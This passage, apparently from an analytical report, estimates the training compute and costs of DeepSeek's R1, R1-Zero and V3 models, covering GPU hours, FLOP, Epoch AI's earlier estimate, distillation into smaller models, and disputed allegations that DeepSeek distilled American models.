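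The third stage starts again from the base model, so R1 takes no parameters from R1-Zero or the first RL stage, only text that their models generated. It is therefore debatable whether R1-Zero's training compute should count toward R1's total. DeepSeek needed R1-Zero to produce the cold-start examples, but Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* predicted that most other researchers would skip that step because they could now get such examples from R1.

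### The published GPU hours

DeepSeek does include R1-Zero in the costs that it published in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*:

| Item | H800 GPU hours | Cost at an assumed $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hour figures can be reproduced from the number of chips and the running times. DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter of the number in V3's cluster, for 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. That gives 101,376 and 40,960 GPU hours. DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours, but the table uses 80. Both runs together would have taken about three days if the work had divided perfectly over all 2,048 chips.

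R1's RL must have been much shorter than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero used 9.75 GPU hours per step on average. At that pace, the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage would take about 16,600 GPU hours. The large SFT stage went through 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, which would take about 2,000 GPU hours at V3's pretraining speed. That leaves around 22,000 GPU hours of R1's total for the first RL stage, or some 2,300 steps. This is a rough guess, because DeepSeek does not give the real number and the pace depends on the length of the answers. But even with a large error, R1's two RL stages together would fall well short of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

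Adding 147,000 hours to V3's 2,788,000 gives 2,935,000, or $5.87 million at the same rental price. R1-Zero and R1 account for 5% of the total, and V3's pretraining accounts for 91%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) also arrives at about 5% and adds that RL has since taken a growing share of the compute for frontier models. DeepSeek raised RL's share for V3.2.

#### Why "$294,000" misleads

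Many readers saw only the last line of the table. The subheading of the Scientific American article says that a Chinese start-up "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000", though the article itself explains that this sum comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. A Reuters story that CTV News carried in the same week omits V3's cost. It contrasts the $294,000 with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost his company much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a foundation model, and DeepSeek's equivalent is V3, which accounts for 95% of the combined cost of V3 and R1. The story therefore compares OpenAI's foundation-model cost with the remaining 5% of DeepSeek's.

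The same story also reports that R1 trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $82,000, which doesn't include R1-Zero or the SFT data.

Even the $5.87 million figure omits a good deal of work. Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but it doesn't report the hours for these trials. The table also has no line for training the reward models or for failed attempts. Such work can easily use more compute than the run it prepares for. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU hours for their study of RL methods, on newer chips than DeepSeek's, and the largest single run took 100,000. That was a research project with many deliberate comparisons, so the four-to-one ratio may not apply to DeepSeek, but it shows how much compute it can take to find a method that works.

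### From GPU hours to FLOP

DeepSeek does not publish a FLOP count for R1-Zero, but its training settings allow an estimate. The simplest estimate, like the rule of six for pretraining, counts only operations that use the model's parameters. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, for a total of eight.

- 10,400 steps × 512 answers ≈ 5.3 million answers
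- 5.3 million × 4,000 to 10,000 tokens ≈ 21 to 53 billion tokens
- 21 to 53 billion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same kind of count, so R1-Zero's RL comes to between 0.2% and 0.5% of it.

The mean length of an answer is the least certain input. DeepSeek shows it only as a curve, which rises throughout training. Epoch AI estimated an average of about 4,000 tokens from the January version of the curve, which covered about 8,000 steps. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and the answers became much longer. For the whole run to average 10,000 tokens, answers in the last 2,200 steps would have had to average about 32,000. That seems too high, so the true mean is probably in the lower half of the range.

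The number of answers is also uncertain. DeepSeek writes that the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the training questions. At 32 questions per step, this implies 208,000 questions, but DeepSeek lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. If the model instead made 1.6 passes over those 88,000, it wrote 2.3 million answers and the FLOP count falls by more than half, which would make RL's share even smaller.

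The count also omits the reference copy and attention. The reference copy adds about two operations per parameter for every token. Attention adds further operations, particularly during generation. Epoch AI estimates that V3 then needs about as much arithmetic for attention as for its parameters once the context reaches 5,000 tokens. Including both might raise the total by half or three quarters, but it would still be below 1% of pretraining compute.

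#### Why the two shares differ

R1-Zero's RL thus took 3.8% as many GPU hours as V3's pretraining for 0.2% to 0.5% as many FLOP. Its chips must have worked at a far lower utilisation:

| | V3 pretraining | R1-Zero RL |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 21 to 53 billion |
| FLOP, parameters only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,540 | 58 to 146 |
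| Utilisation of the 16-bit peak | 35% | 1.7% to 4.4% |

Each chip processed tokens 10 to 26 times as slowly in RL as in pretraining, mostly because of generation. To produce one token for each unfinished answer, the chips have to fetch the parameters of every expert that any of those tokens needs. This takes about the same time whether an expert processes one token or a hundred. If the whole cluster had shared one copy of the model, each of the 256 experts in a layer would have received an average of 256 tokens with 8,192 answers in progress, but only 16 once all but 500 answers had finished. DeepSeek spread the questions over several copies, so each expert in a copy received even fewer.

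The last few answers therefore occupy many chips while requiring very little arithmetic. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps correspond to 650 rounds of generation over 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. At the generation speeds Zhao and colleagues give for V3, an answer would take five to eight minutes to reach the original limit of 32,768 tokens, and nine to 16 minutes to reach the later limit. DeepSeek tried to shorten this wait by having V3's extra layer draft upcoming tokens and by duplicating the busiest experts.

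Switching between tasks also takes time. DeepSeek's system generates answers, then runs the reference copy, then trains. After each phase, it moves the models it no longer needs out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase.

The SFT data allows a rough check on how much of the slowness comes from this alternation. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU hours to create the data, which included about 4 billion tokens of correct reasoning. That is at least 225 tokens per second per GPU, and including the rejected answers would raise the rate. Generation without training in between was evidently faster than the full RL loop, though still far slower than pretraining.

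Khatri and colleagues later tested a system in which some chips generate answers continuously while others train. The generating chips switch to new parameters as soon as these are ready, even in the middle of an answer. The system reached about the same final performance as one that generates a large batch and then trains on it, as DeepSeek's did, but used much less compute because fewer chips stood idle.

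Khatri and colleagues also write that R1-Zero used 3.75% of V3's pretraining "compute", and Lambert's 5% is a share of "compute" too. Both figures are actually shares of GPU hours, so multiplying them by V3's FLOP overestimates the arithmetic in R1-Zero's RL by a factor of roughly ten. GPU hours are still the better unit for questions about how DeepSeek allocated its resources, because export controls made chips scarce and a chip that is waiting for a slow answer cannot do anything else. The FLOP share is more useful for comparing RL runs on different hardware or with different software, because it doesn't change when engineers remove idle time.

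### An early estimate and its correction

In January 2025, before DeepSeek published its GPU hours, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips were used as efficiently as in pretraining. The FLOP estimate was very wrong and the dollar estimate only moderately wrong. The original version of the R1 paper gave neither the number of questions per step nor the number of answers per question, so Epoch AI took both from an earlier DeepSeek project.

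| | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's later figures | Estimate divided by later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Mean length in tokens | 4,000 | 4,000 to 10,000 | 0.4 to 1 |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^22 | 40 to 100 |
| Utilisation of the 16-bit peak | 35%, as in pretraining | 1.7% to 4.4% | 8 to 20 |
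| Cost | $1 million | $202,000 | 5 |

The bad guess was the batch size. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per step, 128 times the actual 512. It had named the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty, but the alternative it considered would have changed its estimate only by a factor of two.

The estimate also assumed too high a utilisation, which partly offset the error in FLOP. Assuming too many FLOP made the cost estimate 40 to 100 times too high, while assuming too much work per chip made it 8 to 20 times too low, so the combined estimate of $1 million was only five times too high. Using the correct batch size but keeping the utilisation of pretraining would have given $10,000 to $26,000 for R1-Zero, a larger proportional error.

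Epoch AI tested its result in two ways, but neither could reveal that it had counted too many answers. It first calculated how long the run would take if all the answers in each step were generated in parallel, at 50 tokens per second, and got seven to eight days. The actual run took just over eight. But that calculation uses only the number of steps and the length of the answers, so it gives the same result for any batch size. Epoch AI then multiplied its 2 trillion tokens by DeepSeek's public price for V3's output, $1.10 per million tokens or $0.30 with a discount, and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million. That token count already included the extra answers.

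Correcting the number of tokens changes the result of the second test. R1-Zero's RL cost between $3.80 and $9.50 per million tokens, several times the price at which DeepSeek was selling V3's output. Part of the difference is the cost of training on the tokens, but a service with many customers can also keep its chips busy, since new requests replace finished ones. Epoch AI had considered it unrealistic for utilisation in RL to be five times lower than in pretraining, but it turned out to be even lower. The RL was still cheap because DeepSeek generated so few answers.

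Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1's training after V3 was also $1 million, compared with the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported. Epoch AI still correctly concluded that this training cost far less than V3's pretraining.

### What the RL bought

Over its 101,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. A majority vote over several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Most of the progress was on hard problems. On MATH, an older set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

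Starting from 15.6% makes the gain from RL look somewhat larger than it was, because a base model has had no training in answering questions. The finished V3 scores 39.2% on the same test, which would put the gain at 39 points instead of 62. But 39 is probably too low, because V3 had already learned from the answers of an R1-type model.

Some of the AIME problems may also have been in V3's training data, which runs to July 2024, several months after that year's competition. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question, but it acknowledges that this could have missed paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad for secondary schools is a cleaner test because DeepSeek says it took place after the data ended. R1-Zero scores 88.1% on it and V3 43.2%, so memorisation can't explain most of the improvement.

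By the standards of early 2025, this was a lot of RL. Interconnects compared it with Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers typically ran hundreds of RL steps, and only about 50 on their largest models. Interconnects also suggested that R1-Zero's curves could have kept rising with more training. DeepSeek later reported that scores and answer lengths both jumped when it raised the length limit at step 8,200, which supports this.

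Further RL would probably have brought smaller returns at some point. Khatri and colleagues found that they could predict the results of long RL runs from the early part of the run with an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, doubling the compute from C_mid takes the model from a half to two thirds of its possible gain, so the second half of the compute adds a third as much as the first. DeepSeek has not published a fit of this kind for R1-Zero, and the ceiling depends on the method. In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

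The gains were also narrow. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, V3 resolves 42.0% of the problems, R1-Zero 43.2% and R1 49.2%. DeepSeek says it did little RL on software engineering because each attempt takes so long to evaluate. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1-Zero and R1 both score about 30%, against 25% for V3 and 47% for OpenAI's o1.

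## Counting distillation, given and received

V3 and several related models gained part of their ability through distillation, so part of the compute behind them is counted under the teacher models. DeepSeek trained six small open models on data it had made for R1, and it had already trained V3 on answers from an earlier R1-type model. US companies and government agencies also accuse DeepSeek of training on answers from American models. Training on a set of answers takes few GPU hours, so the hours alone are a poor measure of how much the student model gained.

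### From R1's data to six small models

DeepSeek did not make a special dataset for the small models. It reused the one it had built for the third stage of R1's own training, for which *DeepSeek-R1* gives these figures:

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | 36% |
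| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion | 100% |

General samples, such as writing, translation and factual questions, make up 22% of the dataset's samples but only 6% of its length, so almost all of the compute in this kind of distillation goes into mathematics and code.

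The model from R1's first RL stage generated the reasoning samples, which DeepSeek filtered for correctness. When no fixed rule could check an answer, DeepSeek used V3 to compare it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Many of the general samples came from V3's own SFT data.

The teacher was an intermediate model, not the finished R1, although DeepSeek describes the samples as generated with R1. The intermediate model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1.

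The students were existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Each went through the data two or three times. DeepSeek used only SFT, although it believes that adding RL could have improved the students substantially. It has not published the GPU hours, but the rule of six gives an estimate for the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

- 6 × 32 billion × 4.31 billion tokens ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP per pass
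- two to three passes ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP
- at 343 trillion operations per second per chip, as in V3's pretraining, ≈ 1,300 to 2,000 GPU hours

At $2 an hour, that costs $2,700 to $4,000. The speed is an assumption, because Qwen trains faster without experts to route tokens between, but DeepSeek may have used 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. The next table gives the hours for all six students, calculated the same way. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the MATH collection, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems.

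| Student | Estimated GPU hours | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 60 to 90 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 290 to 440 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 340 to 500 | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 590 to 880 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 1,300 to 2,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
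| Llama, 70 billion | 2,900 to 4,400 | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

Together the six students would have taken roughly 5,500 to 8,300 GPU hours, less than 0.3% of the total for V3 and R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not reason at length, scores 9.3% on AIME 2024. Even the smallest student scores higher there, though it does not beat GPT-4o on the science questions or LiveCodeBench.

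These low costs depend on Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen2.5, which used 18 trillion tokens according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. If the 32-billion-parameter version was trained on all of them, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's by the same rule. DeepSeek's distillation added less than 0.1% to that. So a student that appears to cost $4,000 depends on two large pretraining runs, one at Alibaba and one at DeepSeek.

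### Distillation against RL on the same Qwen model

DeepSeek also tested whether the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could have learned to reason by itself. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Zero from the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science questions, using R1-Zero's batch size and 16 answers per question. The comparison below also includes QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size. The majority vote is over 64 answers per question.

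| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL only) | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distillation only) | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba's model) | 50.0% | 60.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% | 41.9% |

RL brought the model level with Alibaba's, but distillation produced much better results on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on large-scale RL need enormous amounts of compute and may still not match distilled ones. It also concluded that moving "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may require stronger base models and more RL.

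The gap in compute was probably also large. DeepSeek does not report the GPU hours for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, but scaling R1-Zero's 101,000 by the number of steps and active parameters gives about 84,000. That could easily be too high, because a smaller model is easier to run efficiently and its answers may have been shorter. Even a quarter of that estimate would be ten times the GPU hours used to train the distilled model.

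However, this comparison leaves out the compute used to create the teacher. To get the samples, DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero, run the cold-start and first RL stages of R1, and then generate the data. These steps took about 128,000 GPU hours on top of V3's pretraining, based on the rough split of R1's hours in the previous section. For a company with no teacher that wanted a single 32-billion-parameter model, RL would have taken less compute but produced a worse model. Distillation saves compute when the teacher already exists or when one teacher serves many students, and both were true for DeepSeek.

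The experiment does clearly show that RL compute improves large models more than small ones. DeepSeek's first attempts at RL used a conventional model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with a 32-billion-parameter model and with mixture-of-experts models of 230 and 671 billion.

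In one partial exception, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. But a newer Qwen mathematics model of the same size reached 55.5% through distillation.

A student can outperform its teacher. After DeepSeek trained V3's base model on the same 800,000 samples, the model scored 78.1% on AIME, about four points higher than the teacher that wrote the reasoning. The filtering helps explain this, since the student was trained only on the teacher's correct answers. The strength of the base model matters too, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored just below the teacher.

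### Distillation inside DeepSeek

V3 itself learned from an R1-type model before R1 was public. Its SFT set had 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, code contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek started from the answers of what it calls an internal DeepSeek-R1 model. These were accurate, but too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking, so DeepSeek did not train V3 on them directly. The V3 report describes a longer route:

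1. For each domain, DeepSeek trained an expert model with SFT and RL. (These experts are whole models, unrelated to the experts inside a mixture-of-experts layer.)
2. The SFT examples came in two forms. One paired a problem with its original, ordinary answer. The other paired the problem with R1's answer and added an instruction to reflect and check.
3. During several hundred steps of RL, the expert learned to combine the two styles, even without the instruction.
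4. The expert then wrote answers to the training problems, and DeepSeek selected the good ones for V3.

V2.5, an update of V2, wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them.

To measure the effect of the R1 data, DeepSeek trained V2.5 with and without it:

| | LiveCodeBench | Average length in tokens | MATH-500 | Average length in tokens |
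|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2.5 with ordinary short reasoning | 31.1% | 718 | 74.6% | 769 |
| V2.5 with data from the R1-trained experts | 37.4% | 783 | 83.2% | 1,510 |

Distillation added 6.3 points in code and 8.6 in mathematics when DeepSeek tested it on V2.5. The mathematics answers also became almost twice as long, so part of the gain comes from using more compute per answer. For V3, DeepSeek chose settings that balanced accuracy against length. It credits distillation for much of V3's strength in mathematics, but has not published a version of V3 trained without distillation. The V2.5 result is a reasonable guide to whether distillation helped V3 but a poor guide to how much, because V3 is a much stronger base model.

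#### Why 5,000 hours cannot include the teacher

DeepSeek counts 5,000 GPU hours for all of V3's post-training, and the model's own SFT and RL fit easily within that. If the 1.5 million SFT examples averaged 2,000 tokens, two passes would process 6 billion tokens and take about 1,100 GPU hours at pretraining speed, leaving almost 4,000 for RL.

V3's post-training budget of 5,000 GPU hours is too small to include training an R1-type teacher. R1-Zero's RL alone took 101,000 GPU hours, twenty times that budget. The internal model may have had less training than R1-Zero, but even a twentieth as much would have used the whole budget and left nothing for V3 itself. The expert models come closer to fitting. At R1-Zero's average of 9.75 GPU hours per step, training three experts for 300 steps each would take about 8,800 hours. Shorter answers would reduce that figure, and DeepSeek does not state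 whether the 5,000 hours cover the experts.

The released R1 cannot have been V3's teacher either, because its training depended on the finished V3. DeepSeek used V3 to tidy R1's cold-start examples, judge answers and build the preference data for R1's reward model, and it reused parts of V3's SFT set. The likely order is an early R1-type model, then V3, then R1. Some of the data passed from V2.5 into V3's SFT set, then into R1's, and finally into the Qwen and Llama students.

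#### Counting each run once

Because these models were used to train one another, adding up compute by model can count the same training twice. The safest method is to list each training run once. DeepSeek's published runs for V3, R1-Zero and R1 then total 2,935,000 GPU hours, and the six small distilled models add perhaps 7,000 more.

The only open question is whether the total includes the compute used to train the internal teacher. If the teacher was an early stage of the runs that became R1-Zero or R1, the 147,000 hours published for R1 already include it. If it was a separate model, neither of DeepSeek's tables includes it, and the total may be too low by as much as the compute for a second R1-Zero, or about 3%. The total does not count the teacher twice in either case.

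The cost of a single model has two defensible answers, depending on whether the models behind it already exist:

| Model | Its own last steps, in GPU hours | With the models it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 2,788,000, plus the internal teacher |
| R1 | 46,000, including its SFT data | 2,935,000, plus the internal teacher if separate |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1,300 to 2,000 | about 2,920,000, plus the internal teacher if separate, plus Alibaba's pretraining |

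The middle column is the one to use when deciding whether to train one more model, and the right-hand column is for someone starting from nothing. Adding up the right-hand column would overstate the total because it would count V3's pretraining three times. The sum is about 8.6 million GPU hours, almost three times what DeepSeek reported.

The same distinction matters when comparing companies. If an analyst includes the compute for R1's teacher models in DeepSeek's total but uses a competitor's figure for only one final run, the two numbers measure different things. The distinction will matter more for V4, because DeepSeek trains it with on-policy distillation, where teachers correct text the student wrote.

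### Answers from other companies' models

When DeepSeek distills from its own models, the teacher's compute is also DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, some of the compute behind V3 and R1 belonged to competitors and would not appear in DeepSeek's tables. How much of this happened is disputed, and the evidence differs a lot between periods.

Training on another model's answers is common and often permitted. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. It reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. Whether DeepSeek had permission matters for law and policy but doesn't affect the compute, because a stronger model's answers train a student model equally well either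 way.

#### Before and just after R1's release

The accusations closest in time to V3 and R1 are the vaguest. The Decoder reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security team noticed accounts "possibly linked" to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated and blocked the accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that rumours of distillation had circulated since V3's release in December and grew after R1's. OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of its evidence.

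Later accounts are more definite than the statements from that time. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington policy institute, says that OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 had learned partly from ChatGPT. But in the statement The Decoder quotes, OpenAI said that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distil US models, and did not directly address DeepSeek.

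The autumn 2024 activity is the most likely source of any outside help with V3 and R1, because it happened while DeepSeek could still have used the data. But published reports don't establish whether the accounts belonged to DeepSeek, how many answers they collected, or whether those answers were used to train a released model.

#### The claims of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to FDD's summary, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek relied on unauthorised resellers to develop more sophisticated distillation methods. These allegations are more specific than what OpenAI said in 2025, but they mostly concern later models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a Bloomberg story, says the purpose was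 to train the next generation of R1.

The only published number for DeepSeek came eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax are also Chinese developers, and DeepSeek's share of the three companies' total was about 1%. Anthropic based the DeepSeek attribution on shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that it says it traced to specific researchers at the company.

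Anthropic also describes the accounts' prompts. Some had Claude reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training examples of the kind R1 used. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it served as a reward model for RL. Others asked for ways of answering politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic gives no dates for the DeepSeek campaign and names no DeepSeek model trained on the results, so its report cannot be tied to V3 or R1.

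In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Calling the technique neutral defends the practice in general, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek did. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

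All three companies have an interest in this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, Anthropic openly supports export controls, and DeepSeek has reason to present its results as its own work. Still, Anthropic's evidence from payments and metadata is much stronger than a resemblance between two models' answers would be, and DeepSeek staff probably collected Claude's outputs at some point.

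#### DeepSeek's reply

In the version of *DeepSeek-R1* revised for peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek writes that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. But some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have picked up knowledge from other models indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the cooldown phase, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls and developers often use their best data.

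In its reply, DeepSeek accepts that V3 learned from some text written by OpenAI's models and denies only that it included that text on purpose. The reply covers only pretraining. For post-training, DeepSeek's papers name its own models and human annotators as the source of the answers, but they do not identify the source of the training data for V2.5, which wrote some of V3's examples. According to the paper, DeepSeek gave the reviewers R1's SFT and RL data as an attachment, which would have let them examine the answers in that data but not V3's pretraining data.

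It is less likely that R1's reasoning came from OpenAI outputs on the web, because V3's pretraining data ends in July 2024 and OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, that September. The web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 and similar models, but not from o1. DeepSeek also experimented with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was announced. RL raised that model's AIME score well above the ordinary version's, which shows that RL can teach a model to reason without a reasoning model to learn from. This does not rule out that DeepSeek also used o1's answers somewhere in V3's or R1's post-training.

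#### Where the inferences go too far

Several writers have drawn stronger conclusions than this evidence allows. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack and had described in a paper how it used external data. The R1 paper mentions outside material, such as competition problems, textbook questions and the web pages with OpenAI's answers, but it does not describe collecting answers from a competitor's model.

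FDD argues that the 2025 allegation contradicted DeepSeek's low reported training costs, because DeepSeek may have relied on Western models instead of its own hardware. But using ChatGPT's answers would not replace the computation needed to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 2.8 million GPU hours are plausible wherever the text came from. If DeepSeek did use those answers, its reported GPU hours would still be correct, but the same hours would have produced a less capable model without them.

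Just Security, a law and policy site, concludes from the February 2026 disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of Chinese AI in general, but V3's savings from 8-bit arithmetic, sparse experts and overlapped communication came from processing more tokens per GPU hour, which does not depend on the source of the text. Answers from outside models could only have improved what V3 learned per token.

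### How much compute a received answer carries

Even if we had a complete list of the outside answers DeepSeek used, estimates of their value in compute would vary widely depending on the method. Anthropic's 150,000 exchanges, for example, would contain about 0.8 billion tokens if each were as long as the average sample in R1's dataset.

Measured by the compute needed to generate the answers and train on them, the exchanges are negligible next to V3's 2.8 million GPU hours. At the rate DeepSeek generated R1's SFT data, generating 0.8 billion tokens would take about 1,000 GPU hours. Two or three passes of training a V3-sized model on them would take another 300 to 450 GPU hours.

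A second measure is all the compute that went into the teacher. For a leading US model, this would be far more than the compute used to generate the exchanges, but attributing all of it to DeepSeek makes little sense. The developer would have trained the teacher anyway, and 150,000 exchanges transfer only a small part of the teacher's abilities.

The most useful measure for comparing a leader and a follower is the compute the follower saved, meaning what it would have needed to reach the same ability without the leader's answers. In DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at most 2,000 GPU hours of training on R1's data improved the model more than RL that may have taken tens of thousands. A small dataset can therefore save many times the compute it took to generate.

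Savings of this kind depend on more than the number of answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, names both the number of outputs and the compute available for training the student as factors. What the answers are for matters as well:

- As general SFT data, 150,000 exchanges would be a modest addition, equal to a tenth of V3's 1.5 million examples.
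- As first examples of reasoning they would be plenty. R1's cold-start stage used only a few thousand.
- As grades they would also go a long way. The data for R1's helpfulness reward model rests on 264,000 judgements by V3, and the Claude exchanges could have supplied more than half that number.

Anthropic argues that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, which would make distillation another reason for export controls. At DeepSeek's reported volume, training on the extracted answers takes very few chips. The argument is stronger for the other work involved. The student must already be a strong base model before such answers are of much use, and a lab using Claude's grades for RL has to generate large numbers of answers on its own chips.

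DeepSeek's tables for V3 and R1 show none of this. They count GPU hours, and a GPU takes as long to train on a thousand tokens from ChatGPT as on a thousand from R1-Zero or a person. Fees for another company's API would not show up either, because DeepSeek calculated its dollar figures by multiplying GPU hours by $2.

The tables list 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training. At V3's pretraining speed, that is enough to process about 28 billion tokens, so post-training cannot have used more than that from any source. The tables set no useful limit for pretraining. If one token in a thousand of V3's web text came from OpenAI's models, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than three times the size of R1's SFT dataset, and pretraining would still have taken 2,664,000 GPU hours.

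## From the final-run cost to the compute DeepSeek held

V3 and R1 together took 2,935,000 GPU hours, or $5.87 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. A fleet of 335 chips running for a year would supply that many hours. In late January 2025, Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The two dollar figures are consistent, because the larger is the price of buying a fleet and the smaller is the price of renting part of it for two months.

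The size of the fleet still matters because it limits how much compute DeepSeek could have used for R&D. But the evidence about fleet size is much weaker than that about the GPU hours of the final runs.

### The estimate of 50,000 chips

Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and a chip Nvidia later made for China, the H20. They count about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and say DeepSeek has ordered many more H20s. The remaining 30,000 or so would have to be H20s, and it is unclear how many of these had arrived. DeepSeek shares the chips, which are in several locations, with High-Flyer.

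A separate claim at the time gave DeepSeek 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues reject it, and the difference is large. To stay under the October 2023 export threshold, a chip has to perform fewer than 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H20 manages about 148 trillion, 15% of the H100's speed. Converting the estimate into H100s by arithmetic speed gives:

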